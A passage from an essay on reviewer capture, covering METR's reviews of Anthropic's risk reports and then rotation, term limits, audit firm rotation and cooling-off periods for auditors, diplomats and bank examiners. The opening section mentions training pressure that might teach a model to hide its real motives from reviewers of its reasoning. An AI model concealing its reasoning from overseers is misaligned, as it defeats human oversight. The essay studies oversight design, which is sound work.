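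Access clearly made that report better. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to leave out its real motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one.

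By May METR's tone had changed, and it objected to how Anthropic used a small staff survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. The survey was too small and its answers too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

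The November work went much deeper. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They compared Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other confidential material and, as KSL reports, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It is hard to say by how much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's headline estimate was about a doubling, but it compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period, not with the pace expected without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

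METR's criticism of Anthropic therefore grew along with its access, the opposite of what clientitis should produce. But the reviews had different subjects and staff, so they are not repeated measurements of the same thing. The November review may have been harsher because Anthropic had a weaker case. Its models had become more capable, and a claim that was easy to defend for Claude Opus 4 could be hard to defend for its successors. The FDA study could track individual investigators who returned to the same plant, but METR's relationship with Anthropic is between organisations, and the third review may have included researchers who were new to it. If some of METR's staff had become more lenient, their new colleagues' criticism could have hidden the change.

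Three reviews are also very few. Even if severity had nothing to do with date, three reviews of different severity would run from mildest to harshest one time in six. An effect as small as the one Short and colleagues found would not be visible, because 4 per cent of the 12 objections in METR's October 2025 review (9 minor and 3 significant) is about half an objection.

METR was hardest on Anthropic's arguments but agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. A lab can probably tolerate a reviewer who calls its reasoning weak but endorses its conclusion, so a reviewer under pressure might settle on that position. An honest reviewer would take the same position if the conclusion was right, and so far no catastrophe has shown it to be wrong. No one without a history at Anthropic assessed the same unredacted material, so there is no such assessment to compare with METR's.

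Even the direction of the November finding is ambiguous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, while people inside the labs had been reporting it for some time. METR's researchers moved towards the insiders' view during their stay, because of either capture or good evidence. But they also criticised the company's public account, which suggests they had not simply adopted its position.

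An earlier draft of the October review had 23 objections, 17 minor and 6 significant, while the published version had 12. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of the original objections by improving its own report, and that some of the final 12 were new. Outsiders have to take this on trust, because METR published only the last version. For its 2026 reviews, beginning in March with METR (2026) on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it published both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can now see which objections disappeared after the company replied and check whether it had answered them.

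## Rotation and term limits for individual reviewers

An organisation that worries about clientitis can move its reviewers before they grow too close to a host. Rotation sends each reviewer to another host on a schedule, while a term limit only sets the date by which a reviewer must leave. Both remedies assume that clientitis comes from keeping one person with one host for too long, and that a replacement can take over without much loss.

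### What a move breaks and what it destroys

Rotation ends the daily contact that makes a reviewer care what particular people at the host think of him. He may stay friends with a bank's treasurer after he moves to another bank, but he no longer writes about her work. Rotation also limits the exchange of favours. A host has less reason to be generous to a reviewer who will soon leave, and a reviewer who has accepted its generosity can no longer return the favour once he has moved.

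Rotation also reduces the influence of past decisions. Moore and colleagues imagined an auditor who lets a violation pass because he accepted something almost as bad the year before. His successor didn't make that earlier decision, so he can object without admitting a mistake.

Fixed assumptions are harder to shift. A newcomer helps only if he doesn't already share them, but he usually comes from the same organisation and has had the same training. He also knows less than his predecessor, so he is less able to dispute what his new colleagues tell him. Michael Rubin complained in the Washington Examiner that the American embassy in Seoul makes up for its officers' limited knowledge by inviting academics to speak, and often prefers those who share its biases. A mistaken belief could outlast many officers because none of them stays long enough to disprove it.

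Language skill is the easiest loss from rotation to measure. The State Department's training institute allows about 30 weeks for an English speaker to reach a professional standard in Spanish and about 88 weeks for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. An officer who trains for 88 weeks, serves three years in Seoul and never uses Korean again has spent more than a third of the combined time in class. A second tour in Korea would cut that share to 22 per cent. An officer who learns Spanish for a single three-year tour spends only 16 per cent of the time in class, and can easily be posted next to another Spanish-speaking country.

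A proposal in the Foreign Service Journal (2018) would create a corps of consular officers who take five-year assignments based on the languages they speak. A Spanish speaker might serve in Mexico City, then in the United States, then in Bogotá. He would keep his Spanish but leave his Mexican contacts behind, which is roughly what a remedy for clientitis should do. He could still become attached to Latin America as a whole.

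Contacts and local knowledge rarely survive a move. Rubin thought that even an officer fluent in Korean can need three years to understand the family and school ties in Seoul politics, which is as long as most officers stay. When he leaves, he passes his contacts on to the next officer. After a few changes, the contacts have learned well what the embassy likes to hear, and the latest officer has only his predecessor's notes on them.

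### Kissinger's Global Outlook Program

Henry Kissinger became Secretary of State in September 1973. Allen Keiswetter, then a young officer on the NATO desk, recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that Kissinger gathered Foreign Service officers in the department's courtyard and told them their job was to analyse the "objective circumstances" of a situation and then identify the opportunities and risks for American foreign policy. An officer who mainly explained his host country's point of view would not be doing that job.

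Kissinger then announced the Global Outlook Program, or GLOP, which moved officers who had specialised in one region to another. According to a story Keiswetter had heard, Kissinger went to Mexico City wanting to talk about SALT, the arms-control talks with the Soviet Union, and somebody passed him the pepper too. The story is too neat to be accurate, but it reflects Kissinger's complaint that his diplomats in Latin America knew their own region and took little interest in the issues that mattered most to him.

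He quarreled with the diplomats over more than their knowledge. The index to the State Department's published documents for 1973 to 1976 lists "clientism" once, under a document that also covers leaks, a lack of consensus and a staff panel's discussion of Cyprus, a subject on which the department was divided. Reflexive accusations of the kind Lake later warned against were likely in a department already arguing about leaks and dissent.

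Keiswetter's case shows how crudely the program chose people. He qualified because he had had three assignments in European affairs: a job in the department's intelligence bureau, a year of study at Harvard and his work on the NATO desk. His only foreign post had been Vietnam, so he had had no European host country to become too attached to. The program counted an officer's assignments on a region, which was easy to do, and ignored how long he had lived among the people he reported on.

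Keiswetter asked for an economic job in Beirut, partly because he spoke French. He had no academic training in Middle Eastern affairs and had been to Lebanon only on a stopover. He arrived in August 1975, as the civil war was beginning, and left in the evacuation the following January. Later in 1976 he went to Baghdad, where the United States had a small mission, and within about a year he was head of its economic and commercial section.

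He had not yet studied Arabic, and the section depended heavily on an Iraqi employee, Khalid Talia. The Americans had tested Talia by asking for a report on a market for which Keiswetter could not get any data. Talia delivered it in a few days, with statistics and specific opportunities for American companies. They hired him and suspected from the start that the regime had sent him. Some months later he more or less confirmed it over lunch, telling Keiswetter, "I am a rose, I am a plant." Talia kept supplying contacts and news about the regime, and he got the Americans permission to travel to Kurdistan on condition that he escorted them.

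An Arabic speaker might have relied less on Talia, but the Iraqi government also controlled whom foreigners could meet. Even the head of the mission, Marshall Wiley, an old-school Arabist (as the department's Middle East specialists were known), had to work with Talia. So the arrangement can't be blamed on GLOP alone.

The program's critics think it did its worst damage among the Arabists. An opinion columnist in the Foreign Service Journal (2006) called the program "infamous" and said it had moved everyone infected with localitis, which others might call expertise. According to the columnist, many Arabists left for better-paid work rather than spend a couple of tours elsewhere, and the department lost a good part of its knowledge of the Middle East.

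The column gives no figures, and its author was arguing against Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice's plans to move diplomats around the world, so he had a reason to remember the earlier upheaval as a disaster. The timing also complicates his claim, because oil prices had roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and companies that wanted a share of the Gulf's new wealth would have been looking for Americans who spoke Arabic regardless of what Kissinger did. Separating the two causes would require knowing how many Arabists resigned before and after the program, and how many of those who resigned had been ordered to move under it.

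The program also brought a gain, because over many years it turned Keiswetter from a NATO specialist into a Middle East specialist. He said that his posting to Beirut began his career in Near Eastern affairs, and he later served in Tunis, Sanaa and Riyadh. But an officer who leaves takes twenty years of knowledge with him, while his replacement needs most of those years to acquire it. The columnist quoted an Army chief of staff who said that the longest wait in his service was for a senior officer, because it took him twenty years to "grow" a general.

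Donald Rumsfeld, then the ambassador to NATO, also preferred newcomers. In 1974 the personnel office sent him a list of experienced NATO hands, including Keiswetter, for openings on his staff. Rumsfeld rejected all of them because he wanted new people, and the office found him officers from Africa, Latin America and Asia who had no NATO experience. Then Nixon resigned, and President Ford called Rumsfeld to the White House before the new staff had reached Brussels. His successor, David Bruce, inherited the inexperienced staff that Rumsfeld had wanted.

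Newcomers do not always see what long-serving staff have missed. William Sullivan became ambassador in Tehran in 1977, after a posting in the Philippines, with no previous attachment to the Shah. Yet he did not suggest to Washington that the Shah might fall until November 1978, no earlier than the CIA's analysts did.

### How long American reviewers may stay

The department never went back to long postings. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2007), a later career plan should ensure that officers gain wider regional experience than many had in the past. Other American agencies have set their own limits, most of them longer than a diplomat's tour.

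| Reviewer | Usual limit | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Service officer | 2 or 3 years in a post, 1 year in some of the most dangerous | Prevent clientitis and broaden experience |
| Resident inspector at a nuclear plant | 7 years at a site | Objectivity |
| Manager of a Federal Reserve supervisory team | 5 years | "Fresh eyes" |
| Examiner in charge of a large national bank | 5 years | Independence from the bank |
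| Lead audit partner of a listed company | 5 years, then 5 years away | A fresh look without too much loss of continuity |

The Foreign Service Act of 1980 also requires the State Department to seek to give every career officer an assignment in the United States at least once every fifteen years. That addresses Ferrara's complaint that diplomats lose touch with the country they represent, although fifteen years is a long interval.

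The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. They have offices on site and watch operations every day, so they are closer to their host than almost any other inspectors. Each plant has its own equipment, repair history and staff, which is a good reason to let inspectors stay seven years instead of three. Changing plants is also expensive for inspectors, because the next plant may be hundreds of miles away and their families have to move with them.

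In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars an audit firm from keeping the same lead or reviewing partner on a listed company's audit for more than five years in a row. The profession's own limit had been seven years, followed by two years away. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules under the Act lengthened the break to five years for these two partners. Other senior members of the audit team may stay seven years and must then leave for two. The commission said it wanted to balance a "fresh look" against continuity and audit quality.

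The break lets an audit firm use a partner's knowledge of the client again after someone else has checked his work. Ball and colleagues' results for medical-device plants offer some support for this: an investigator's earlier experience of a plant did no apparent harm when another investigator had inspected it in the meantime. After five years, though, much of what the partner knew will be out of date.

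### Why the best limit depends on the job

The invented company auditor from the comparison of audit studies, who learns the business while growing too familiar with it, can show how to set a limit. The number of faults he misses, out of every 100, follows a formula:

faults missed in year *n* = 30 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2(*n* − 1)

The auditor does his best work in his fourth year, when he misses about 10 faults. Replacing him then would be a mistake, because his successor would start again at 30. The firm should look at the average number of faults missed per year over a whole stay. That average is 30 if the firm changes auditors every year, about 17 if it changes them every four years and 14.5 if it waits eight, after which it starts to rise. In general, a firm should keep a reviewer as long as he will miss fewer faults next year than his yearly average so far, even if he has been getting worse for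 some time.

By the same rule, the auditing company in that example should replace the factory auditor after two years, because his third visit is already worse than his first two.

Now suppose the company auditor's firm keeps good files and gives his successor a proper handover, so that the newcomer misses 15 faults in his first year instead of 30. The best length of stay falls from eight years to five, and the average number of missed faults falls from 14.5 to 9.8. Good records reduce the number of faults missed after each change of reviewer, which makes more frequent changes worthwhile.

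The numbers in this example are invented, so it is a coincidence that they give the same five years as Sarbanes-Oxley. The real rates of learning and of growing familiarity are unknown for most jobs, and the harm from familiarity may not build up as steadily as the formula assumes. In the medical-device study, the risk of a recall had already risen by the second visit. But the example shows why a posting of two or three years could be too short for a diplomat in Seoul and about right in a country whose language he already speaks.

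### What the GAO found at the Federal Reserve

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) examined how the Federal Reserve guards against capture in a program it created in 2010 to supervise the largest financial firms, then numbering thirteen. Four regional Reserve Banks handled daily supervision, each with a dedicated team for every firm in its area. A committee of senior officials, chaired from Washington, approved the final ratings.

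All the Reserve Banks had a policy of rotating the managers of these teams every five years. Such a rule is easy to enforce because anyone can count the years. GAO's main criticisms concerned rules that were harder to check, such as those on recording disagreements and encouraging staff to speak up. It concluded that weak guidance and monitoring limited how sure the Federal Reserve could be that the four banks were applying its policies consistently.

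In 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that some managers at the New York Fed asked for little documentation and barred examiners from dealing with a bank unless the manager was present, while others encouraged open discussion. Several examiners and some managers told GAO that the head of a team still set its tone. Moving a manager can therefore change how a whole team behaves, either by freeing examiners from a deferential boss or by replacing a boss who welcomed dissent with one who does not.

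Poor records make rotation riskier. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in 2015, found too little documentation in New York and Richmond to show whether supervisors had properly considered dissenting views. Boston and San Francisco had kept adequate records. To find out which warnings his predecessor had set aside, a new manager in New York might have had to ask the team, who had taken part in those decisions, or the bank itself. New York later introduced a template for recording changes to examination findings, and Richmond began to require a scribe at the meetings where supervisors discussed them.

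Examiners also had few ways to bypass a manager who had lost his independence. Staff in Boston and Richmond did not know how to reach the committee that approved the ratings, and in 2016 none of the four Reserve Banks had a formal way for examiners to report dissent. The Federal Reserve launched a system for this in August 2017, three months before GAO reported. GAO made six recommendations, and the Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with them but described what it was already doing. One step its officials mentioned, moving examiners out of the offices of the banks they supervise, doesn't require replacing the examiners.

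A rotation rule also has to cover the right people. After several American banks failed in 2023, GAO looked at how quickly supervisors had acted on the weaknesses they had found. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, rotated the examiners in charge of its large-bank examinations but did not require rotation for certain case managers, who oversee the same institutions, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. GAO argued that rotating them too would help keep decisions about escalating a concern independent and based on evidence. According to the technology company Starling Trust, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rotate comparable staff.

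The FDIC's examiners could thus look at a bank with fresh eyes but report their findings to someone who had overseen it for years. If that person had come to trust the bank's managers, he could discount each new examiner's worries as inexperience.

### An experiment on rotation and bribery

The economist Klaus Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory. His paper *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004) responded to German federal guidelines that recommended regular rotation in offices where corruption was likely.

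In Abbink's game, one player acted as a firm and another as a public official. The firm could offer the official a payment, which he could accept or refuse. He then chose between two decisions, one of which helped the firm but did more harm than good overall. He could take the money and still not help, so the firm had to trust him. In an earlier version run by Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner, the same firm and official played together throughout. In the new experiment, Abbink paired them at random in every round, so an official seldom knew whether he would meet the same firm again.

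In an experimental bribery game, rotation cut the level of bribes by almost half and the frequency of harmful decisions caused by bribery by two thirds. The comparison group came from an earlier experiment, so its participants might have differed, but the game was the same apart from rotation and the difference is large.

Rotation works against bribery because it limits an official's future dealings with a firm. Suppose that a bribe is worth 9 to an official and that doing the favour costs him 6, so each deal leaves him 3 better off. If he takes the money and does nothing, he saves 6 today but loses the firm's future business. He will do the favour only if he expects at least three more dealings with the firm. If he expects none, he will take the bribe and do nothing, and a firm that understands this will not offer one.

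On this reasoning, rotation in every round should have ended bribery, but more than half of it remained. Some people evidently return a favour even to a stranger they don't expect to meet again. So a reviewer on a single short visit may still feel indebted to a host who has treated him well.

Cognitive capture involves no bargain, so the arithmetic doesn't apply to it. A captured reviewer favours the host because he agrees with it, and he keeps his opinions when he moves. If he has come to think like bankers in general, he will favour the next bank too. Rotation is more likely to help with a reviewer who has only grown attached to one bank's staff, but Abbink's experiment didn't test attachment either.

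Corruption and clientitis may do the most harm at opposite ends of an official's term. An official who must leave after five years has most to gain from a corrupt bargain at the beginning, when many dealings lie ahead. Clientitis, if it grows with familiarity, does most harm towards the end. A short limit helps against both, but a review of a departing official's work should concentrate on his early decisions if the worry is bribery and on his late ones if the worry is clientitis.

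The experiment also left out the main drawback of rotation, the loss of expertise. Abbink's officials could judge every firm equally well from the first round, because there was nothing to learn about it. If an official needed two years to understand a firm's accounts, constant rotation might stop the bribes but leave the official unable to tell a good decision from a bad one. The experiment is good evidence that changing partners weakens an exchange of favours, but it can't show whether a nuclear inspector should stay at a plant for three years or seven.

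### When there is nowhere to rotate to

Rotation requires at least two firms for a reviewer to move between. In 2017, nine of the thirteen firms in the Federal Reserve's program were in the New York Fed's area and two were in Boston's. Richmond had only Bank of America, and San Francisco had only Wells Fargo. A manager in New York could move from one giant bank to another and use most of what he knew, but a manager in San Francisco had to move to smaller banks, other work or another city, which made the same five-year policy closer to a term limit for him.

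The lack of a replacement can be just as awkward. The rules under Sarbanes-Oxley exempt audit firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners from partner rotation, provided that the audit regulator reviews those audits at least every three years. Such a firm may have nobody else qualified to lead the audit, so the partner can stay longer, with the regulator's review as an outside check.

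A term limit wastes more expertise than rotation does, because a reviewer who leaves the field stops using even the general skills he could have taken to another host. It may also change his behavior before he leaves. If his employer has no further post for him, a good or bad report in his last year will make little difference to his pay or promotion.

Some evidence that term limits weaken incentives comes from politicians. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used government audits to compare Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors whom the law barred from standing again. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources. Reviewers are not elected, and misusing public money is much worse than neglecting an inspection, but a reviewer, like a mayor, has less to lose when the appointment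 can't be renewed. The study can't show how far professional pride would make up for this among inspectors.

A fixed end date also discourages learning. Suppose an inspector needs 20 working days to master a plant's new computer system, which would then save him two days a month. Learning it gains him 52 days if he has three years left, but loses him two if he has nine months left. An inspector with nine months left will probably keep working without it, even though his notes would have helped his successor. He may also avoid starting a difficult investigation that he can't finish.

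The drawbacks of term limits depend on what happens after a reviewer's term ends. An organisation can reduce them by paying for a handover, judging the departing reviewer on the notes he leaves, and promising him another job if he does this one well. The promise matters most when there are few organisations to review. If a departing reviewer has no other organisation to review, the employer with the most use for his knowledge may be the one he has been reviewing. Because of the term limit, he also knows exactly when he will need to ask it for work.

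## Replacing the whole reviewing organisation

When an audit firm takes a partner off a client after five years, the new partner has no past mistakes of his own to defend, but his firm does, because it approved the earlier accounts. If he rejects a method that his predecessor accepted, shareholders may ask why the firm accepted it, and perhaps sue. The firm also hopes to keep earning the client's fee. Some countries therefore limit how long a company may keep the same audit firm.

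Without a limit on tenure, a company can keep the same audit firm for generations. According to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, had kept their audit firms for an average of 22 years. About a tenth had kept the same firm for more than 50 years, and the average in that group was over 75.

### The European Union's rule

The EU adopted Regulation 537/2014 after the financial crisis, despite opposition from many auditors. It covers "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) reports that the European Commission feared that auditors who work closely with a company for many years grow too sympathetic to it and repeat last year's work. The Commission also wanted smaller firms to compete with the Big Four (Deloitte,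 EY, KPMG and PwC).

Article 17, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces in full, limits a firm to ten years as a company's auditor. A national government may shorten this limit, or extend it to 20 years if the company invites public bids for the audit after ten years, or to 24 if at least two firms then audit the company jointly. In exceptional cases a regulator can add two more years. A firm that reaches its limit can't audit the company for the next four years, and neither can other members of its network in the EU. A company can't reset the limit by dropping its auditor for a year or two, because CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators, adds together the years on either side of any break shorter than four years.

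Governments have used these options very differently. Mazars' *Europe's new experiment* (2017) lists a limit of seven years in Bulgaria, nine in Italy and Portugal, and ten without extension in five countries, including the Netherlands and Ireland. Most of the others allowed 20 years with a tender. Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 13 different regimes in 30 European countries.

The tender option weakens the rule because the existing firm may bid. Where the national rule allows the full extension, a firm in its ninth year with a client might hope for another ten years, giving it a reason not to annoy the client. With a Dutch client, a firm at the same stage knows it will have to leave.

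### Why the United States declined

Congress considered a similar limit before it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it required only a change of audit partners and told GAO to study requiring a change of firms. GAO surveyed audit firms with at least ten listed clients, along with finance chiefs and audit committee chairs at Fortune 1000 companies. About 85 per cent of the firms and 92 per cent of the companies expected the costs of such a rule to exceed the benefits. Most also thought a new firm would be more likely to miss a serious misstatement in its early years, because it needs at least two or three years to know a company well.

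GAO used their answers to estimate the cost of the first year after a change. Taking the cost of a repeat audit by the old firm as 100, its ranges work out as follows, with rounding:

| First-year cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The audit itself | 121 | 139 |
| The new firm's marketing | 7 | 15 |
| The company's search for a firm | 1 | 19 |
| The company's help to the new auditors | 13 | 54 |
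| Total | 143 | 228 |

The first year would thus cost 43 to 128 per cent more than a repeat audit. GAO warned that this was an illustration, not a representative estimate, and the people who supplied the figures mostly opposed the rule. Even so, the extra cost is small for a big company. Audit fees averaged about 0.04 per cent of operating costs at the larger companies GAO checked. If a company's audit costs doubled in one year out of every ten, it would pay about a tenth more for auditing on average, or roughly an extra 0.004 per cent of its operating costs. The greater worry is that a new firm might miss problems while it is learning about the company.

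The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, let GAO compare companies that changed audit firms with companies that kept theirs. Of the 204 Fortune 1000 companies that changed firms in 2002, mostly because of Andersen's collapse, 8 (3.9 per cent) corrected published accounts for that year because of errors or fraud. Of the 756 that kept their firms, 9 (1.2 per cent) did so. The difference might mean that new auditors notice what old ones overlooked, but in most cases the public filings did not reveal who found the problem, or whether they found it before or after the change. Andersen's clients may also have had worse accounts to begin with.

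GAO concluded that requiring companies to change audit firms might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent, and advised waiting to see how the other reforms worked. A critic wrote in a letter to the head of GAO, published in Accounting Today, that GAO's method could only have led to that conclusion. The criticism has some merit, because GAO surveyed the organisations that would bear the cost and disruption. But GAO also interviewed investors, regulators and consumer advocates, and most of them opposed the requirement at the time too.

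The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee auditors, reopened the question of mandatory audit firm rotation in August 2011. In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, its chairman, James Doty (2011), presented rotation as a counterweight to "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". Another member, Jay Hanson (2011), urged caution in *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*. Companies, audit committees and accounting firms strongly opposed the idea (WilmerHale, *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*). In July 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the board from ever requiring rotation.

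In February 2014 Doty told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the board had no active project on a term limit for auditors, according to *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation is Dead in the US (For Now)* by Dan Goelzer (2014), a former board member. At least one American company already had such a limit. WorldCom's court-appointed monitor required it to change audit firms every ten years, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation*.

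### Italy's long experience

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. For most of that time, a firm served a three-year term that the company could renew twice. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, found that a new firm worked more hours than normal in its first year but charged less, then raised its fees by more than enough to recover the discount. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. They concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation.

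Their result is stronger evidence than the American studies that found weak accounts under new auditors, because Italian law, and not only the choice of auditor or client, ended these relationships. But Italian data can't show how auditors behave in their fifteenth or thirtieth year, because no firm was allowed to stay that long. If familiarity does most of its harm after the ninth year, the Italian rule would have prevented that harm but also kept researchers from measuring the benefit.

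Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, compared audit quality across the three terms. They expected the strictest audits in the last term, when the firm could no longer win a renewal. They judged quality by conservatism, meaning how much more readily accounts recognise losses than gains. Zanella, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, reports that quality was lower in the first two terms than in the third. Inexperience could explain the lower quality in the first term, but after three years a firm should know its client fairly well. The lower quality in the second term therefore suggests that firms were going easy on clients who would soon decide whether to keep them.

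The Italian securities regulator told GAO that compulsory changes of audit firm had been good for investor confidence. But companies used the renewals every three years to push fees down, and the regulator worried that audit firms could not maintain their standards on the lower fees.

### What happened in the Netherlands

The Dutch parliament had planned its own eight-year limit before the EU acted, so many companies changed early. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 Dutch listed companies changed audit firms at least once between 2012 and 2016. They searched annual reports for signs of a strict auditor, such as a qualified opinion, late publication or a profit warning. Almost none of these signs became more or less common around a change of firm.

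The exception was that profit warnings and write-downs were rarer in the outgoing firm's last year, with odds about a third of those in ordinary years. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a firm with no renewal to win can afford to be strict. They compared seven signs across three kinds of year, so one result like this could easily be chance. But it fits GAO's survey, in which 59 per cent of audit firms said they would probably move their best staff to other clients as their time ran out. Thomson Reuters also reports an experiment in which auditors who had to rotate were less likely to challenge a client's questionable accounting. It is therefore uncertain whether auditors elsewhere would be stricter in their last term, as they were in Italy.

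Dutch audit fees usually rose each year, but the median fee fell by 4 per cent in a new firm's first year. Among companies in the main Amsterdam share index, the average fall was 9.4 per cent. De Jong and colleagues attributed this to a "trophy client effect", in which firms offer discounts to win famous clients. One respondent to their survey said firms often charged only half of what a new audit cost in the first year. Such discounts put pressure on the budget in the year that needs the most work. In the same survey, 57 per cent of respondents thought mistakes were more likely in a first-year audit, yet about two thirds wanted a maximum term.

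The rule did not bring in more competitors. Companies more often invited smaller firms to bid, but usually still chose one of the Big Four. Grant Thornton and Accon AVM stopped auditing Dutch public-interest entities in 2019, and Baker Tilly announced that it would follow. De Jong and colleagues attributed these departures mainly to the cost of regulation, legal liability and the need for an international network. Making companies change firms every ten years probably did little to drive smaller firms out, but it did not make the work attractive enough for them to stay.

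Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, reviewed the most recent research and concluded that requiring companies to change audit firms has limited or negative effects on audit quality. They thought that changing the partner may be a better compromise. An earlier review by ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, found the evidence inconclusive, although rotation may make auditors look more independent.

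Singer and Zhang found some support for limiting how long a company keeps the same audit firm. Each extra year with the same firm, up to the tenth, was associated with misstatements lasting about 2 per cent longer, CPA Practice Advisor reports. Misstatements lasted 18 per cent longer after ten years than after one, and staying beyond ten made no further difference. If long tenure is the cause, misstatements under a firm that never leaves would end up lasting 18 per cent longer. The average increase would be about 9 per cent with a change every ten years and about 14 per cent with a change every 20. A tender that lets the old firm stay for a second decade would therefore give up half the gain from changing firms every ten years.

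### What the remedy needs

A company can change its reviewer only if several others are qualified. GAO described a company in a specialised industry where three or four audit firms were capable of doing the work. The current firm had to leave, and another couldn't take over because it sold the company consulting services that auditors may not provide, which left one or two. Among audit committee chairs whose companies used a Big Four firm, 94 per cent would not seriously consider a firm outside the Big Four.

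If only one candidate remains, it can set its own price, and the company can't easily reject it for poor work. If two firms take turns, each will inspect the other's work and later have its own inspected, which may make them more careful or more reluctant to criticise each other. If there is no qualified successor, the regulator has to let the old firm stay, and the two-year extension available in the EU only postpones the problem. AI labs would face a similar shortage, because few organisations can review them. Several people GAO interviewed also thought the Big Four had grown so alike that a new firm would bring less of a fresh view than it once did.

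The second requirement is records that the old reviewer can hand over. The EU regulation requires the outgoing firm to prepare a file for its successor and give it access to relevant information. The American firms that GAO surveyed generally thought that access to the old audit team and its papers was more valuable than extra checks of their own, but several said the old firm's reluctance to cooperate was an obstacle. Without good records, the new auditors depend even more on the company's own staff.

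A detailed file can also pass on the old firm's assumptions. One Dutch respondent objected that a heavily regulated handover defeats the purpose of a fresh perspective. New auditors could reduce this risk by writing down where they think the accounts are weakest before they read their predecessor's conclusions.

Canada tried to keep the old firm's knowledge available. After the Home Bank failed in 1923, the law required two firms to audit each bank and made one of them step aside for at least two years after every two audits. Many banks kept a panel of three firms, and the off-duty firm usually followed the bank's affairs so that it could return. This preserved expertise, but the same few firms could remain close to a bank for decades. Two banks in Alberta failed in 1985 despite the system, and an inquiry found that the government's inspectors had relied heavily on the auditors. Canada dropped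 the requirement in 1991, partly because many people thought it wasn't worth the cost.

Finally, someone other than the host should choose the successor. The EU rule only partly ensures this. As legalblog.ie's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* explains, shareholders appoint the firm after the company's audit committee recommends at least two candidates and states its preference. The committee belongs to the company's board, and the company pays the fee. CEAOB (2021) does not require a new selection procedure for renewals within the ten years.

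A compulsory change also makes these choices more frequent. Historically about 3 per cent of American companies changed audit firms each year, whereas a strict ten-year limit would force an average of at least 10 per cent to do so. Audit firms would then compete for clients more often, and if companies prefer agreeable auditors, a firm that must leave one client has a reason to protect its reputation with the next. A company could also use the scheduled date to replace a strict firm with a gentler one, with less risk of alarming investors, who often treat an unexpected change of auditor as a warning sign.

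GAO asked about a fixed-term contract that the audit firm could leave for good reason but the company could not end early. About 60 per cent of Fortune 1000 companies saw no benefit in it, which is unsurprising, since they would lose the power to dismiss their auditor. Such a contract would protect a strict firm until its term ended, but the company would still choose the next firm.

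## Cooling-off periods before changing sides

A company that has to change its audit firm can still hire the partner who used to run the audit. Rotation and term limits don't prevent this, and may encourage it, since a reviewer whose term has ended needs a new position. A cooling-off period makes reviewers wait before they can work for the organization they reviewed.

A similar wait can apply in the other direction. Someone who leaves a bank to become an examiner may have to stay away from that bank's examinations for a year or two. The bar on joining a host is meant to weaken the hope of a future job, while this one is meant to address old loyalties and the awkwardness of judging one's own work. American securities rules also limit auditors' review of their own work. A person who moves from a company to its audit firm can't take part in auditing any period in which he worked for the company.

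Presidents have usually set the cooling-off periods for political appointees. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* compares the ethics pledges that Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden wrote for them. All three made appointees promise that for two years they would stay out of matters involving a former employer.

Such a promise covers the former employer but not the rest of its industry. In the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023), the researcher Jared Heern pointed to studies in which state commissioners who had worked for utilities or fossil fuel companies tended to make more decisions that benefited the industry, though he said such experience can also be useful. A commissioner who had to stay out of cases involving his old company could still favour other companies in the industry, and in a state with one dominant utility he would have little left to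 decide.

### Three rules and where they came from

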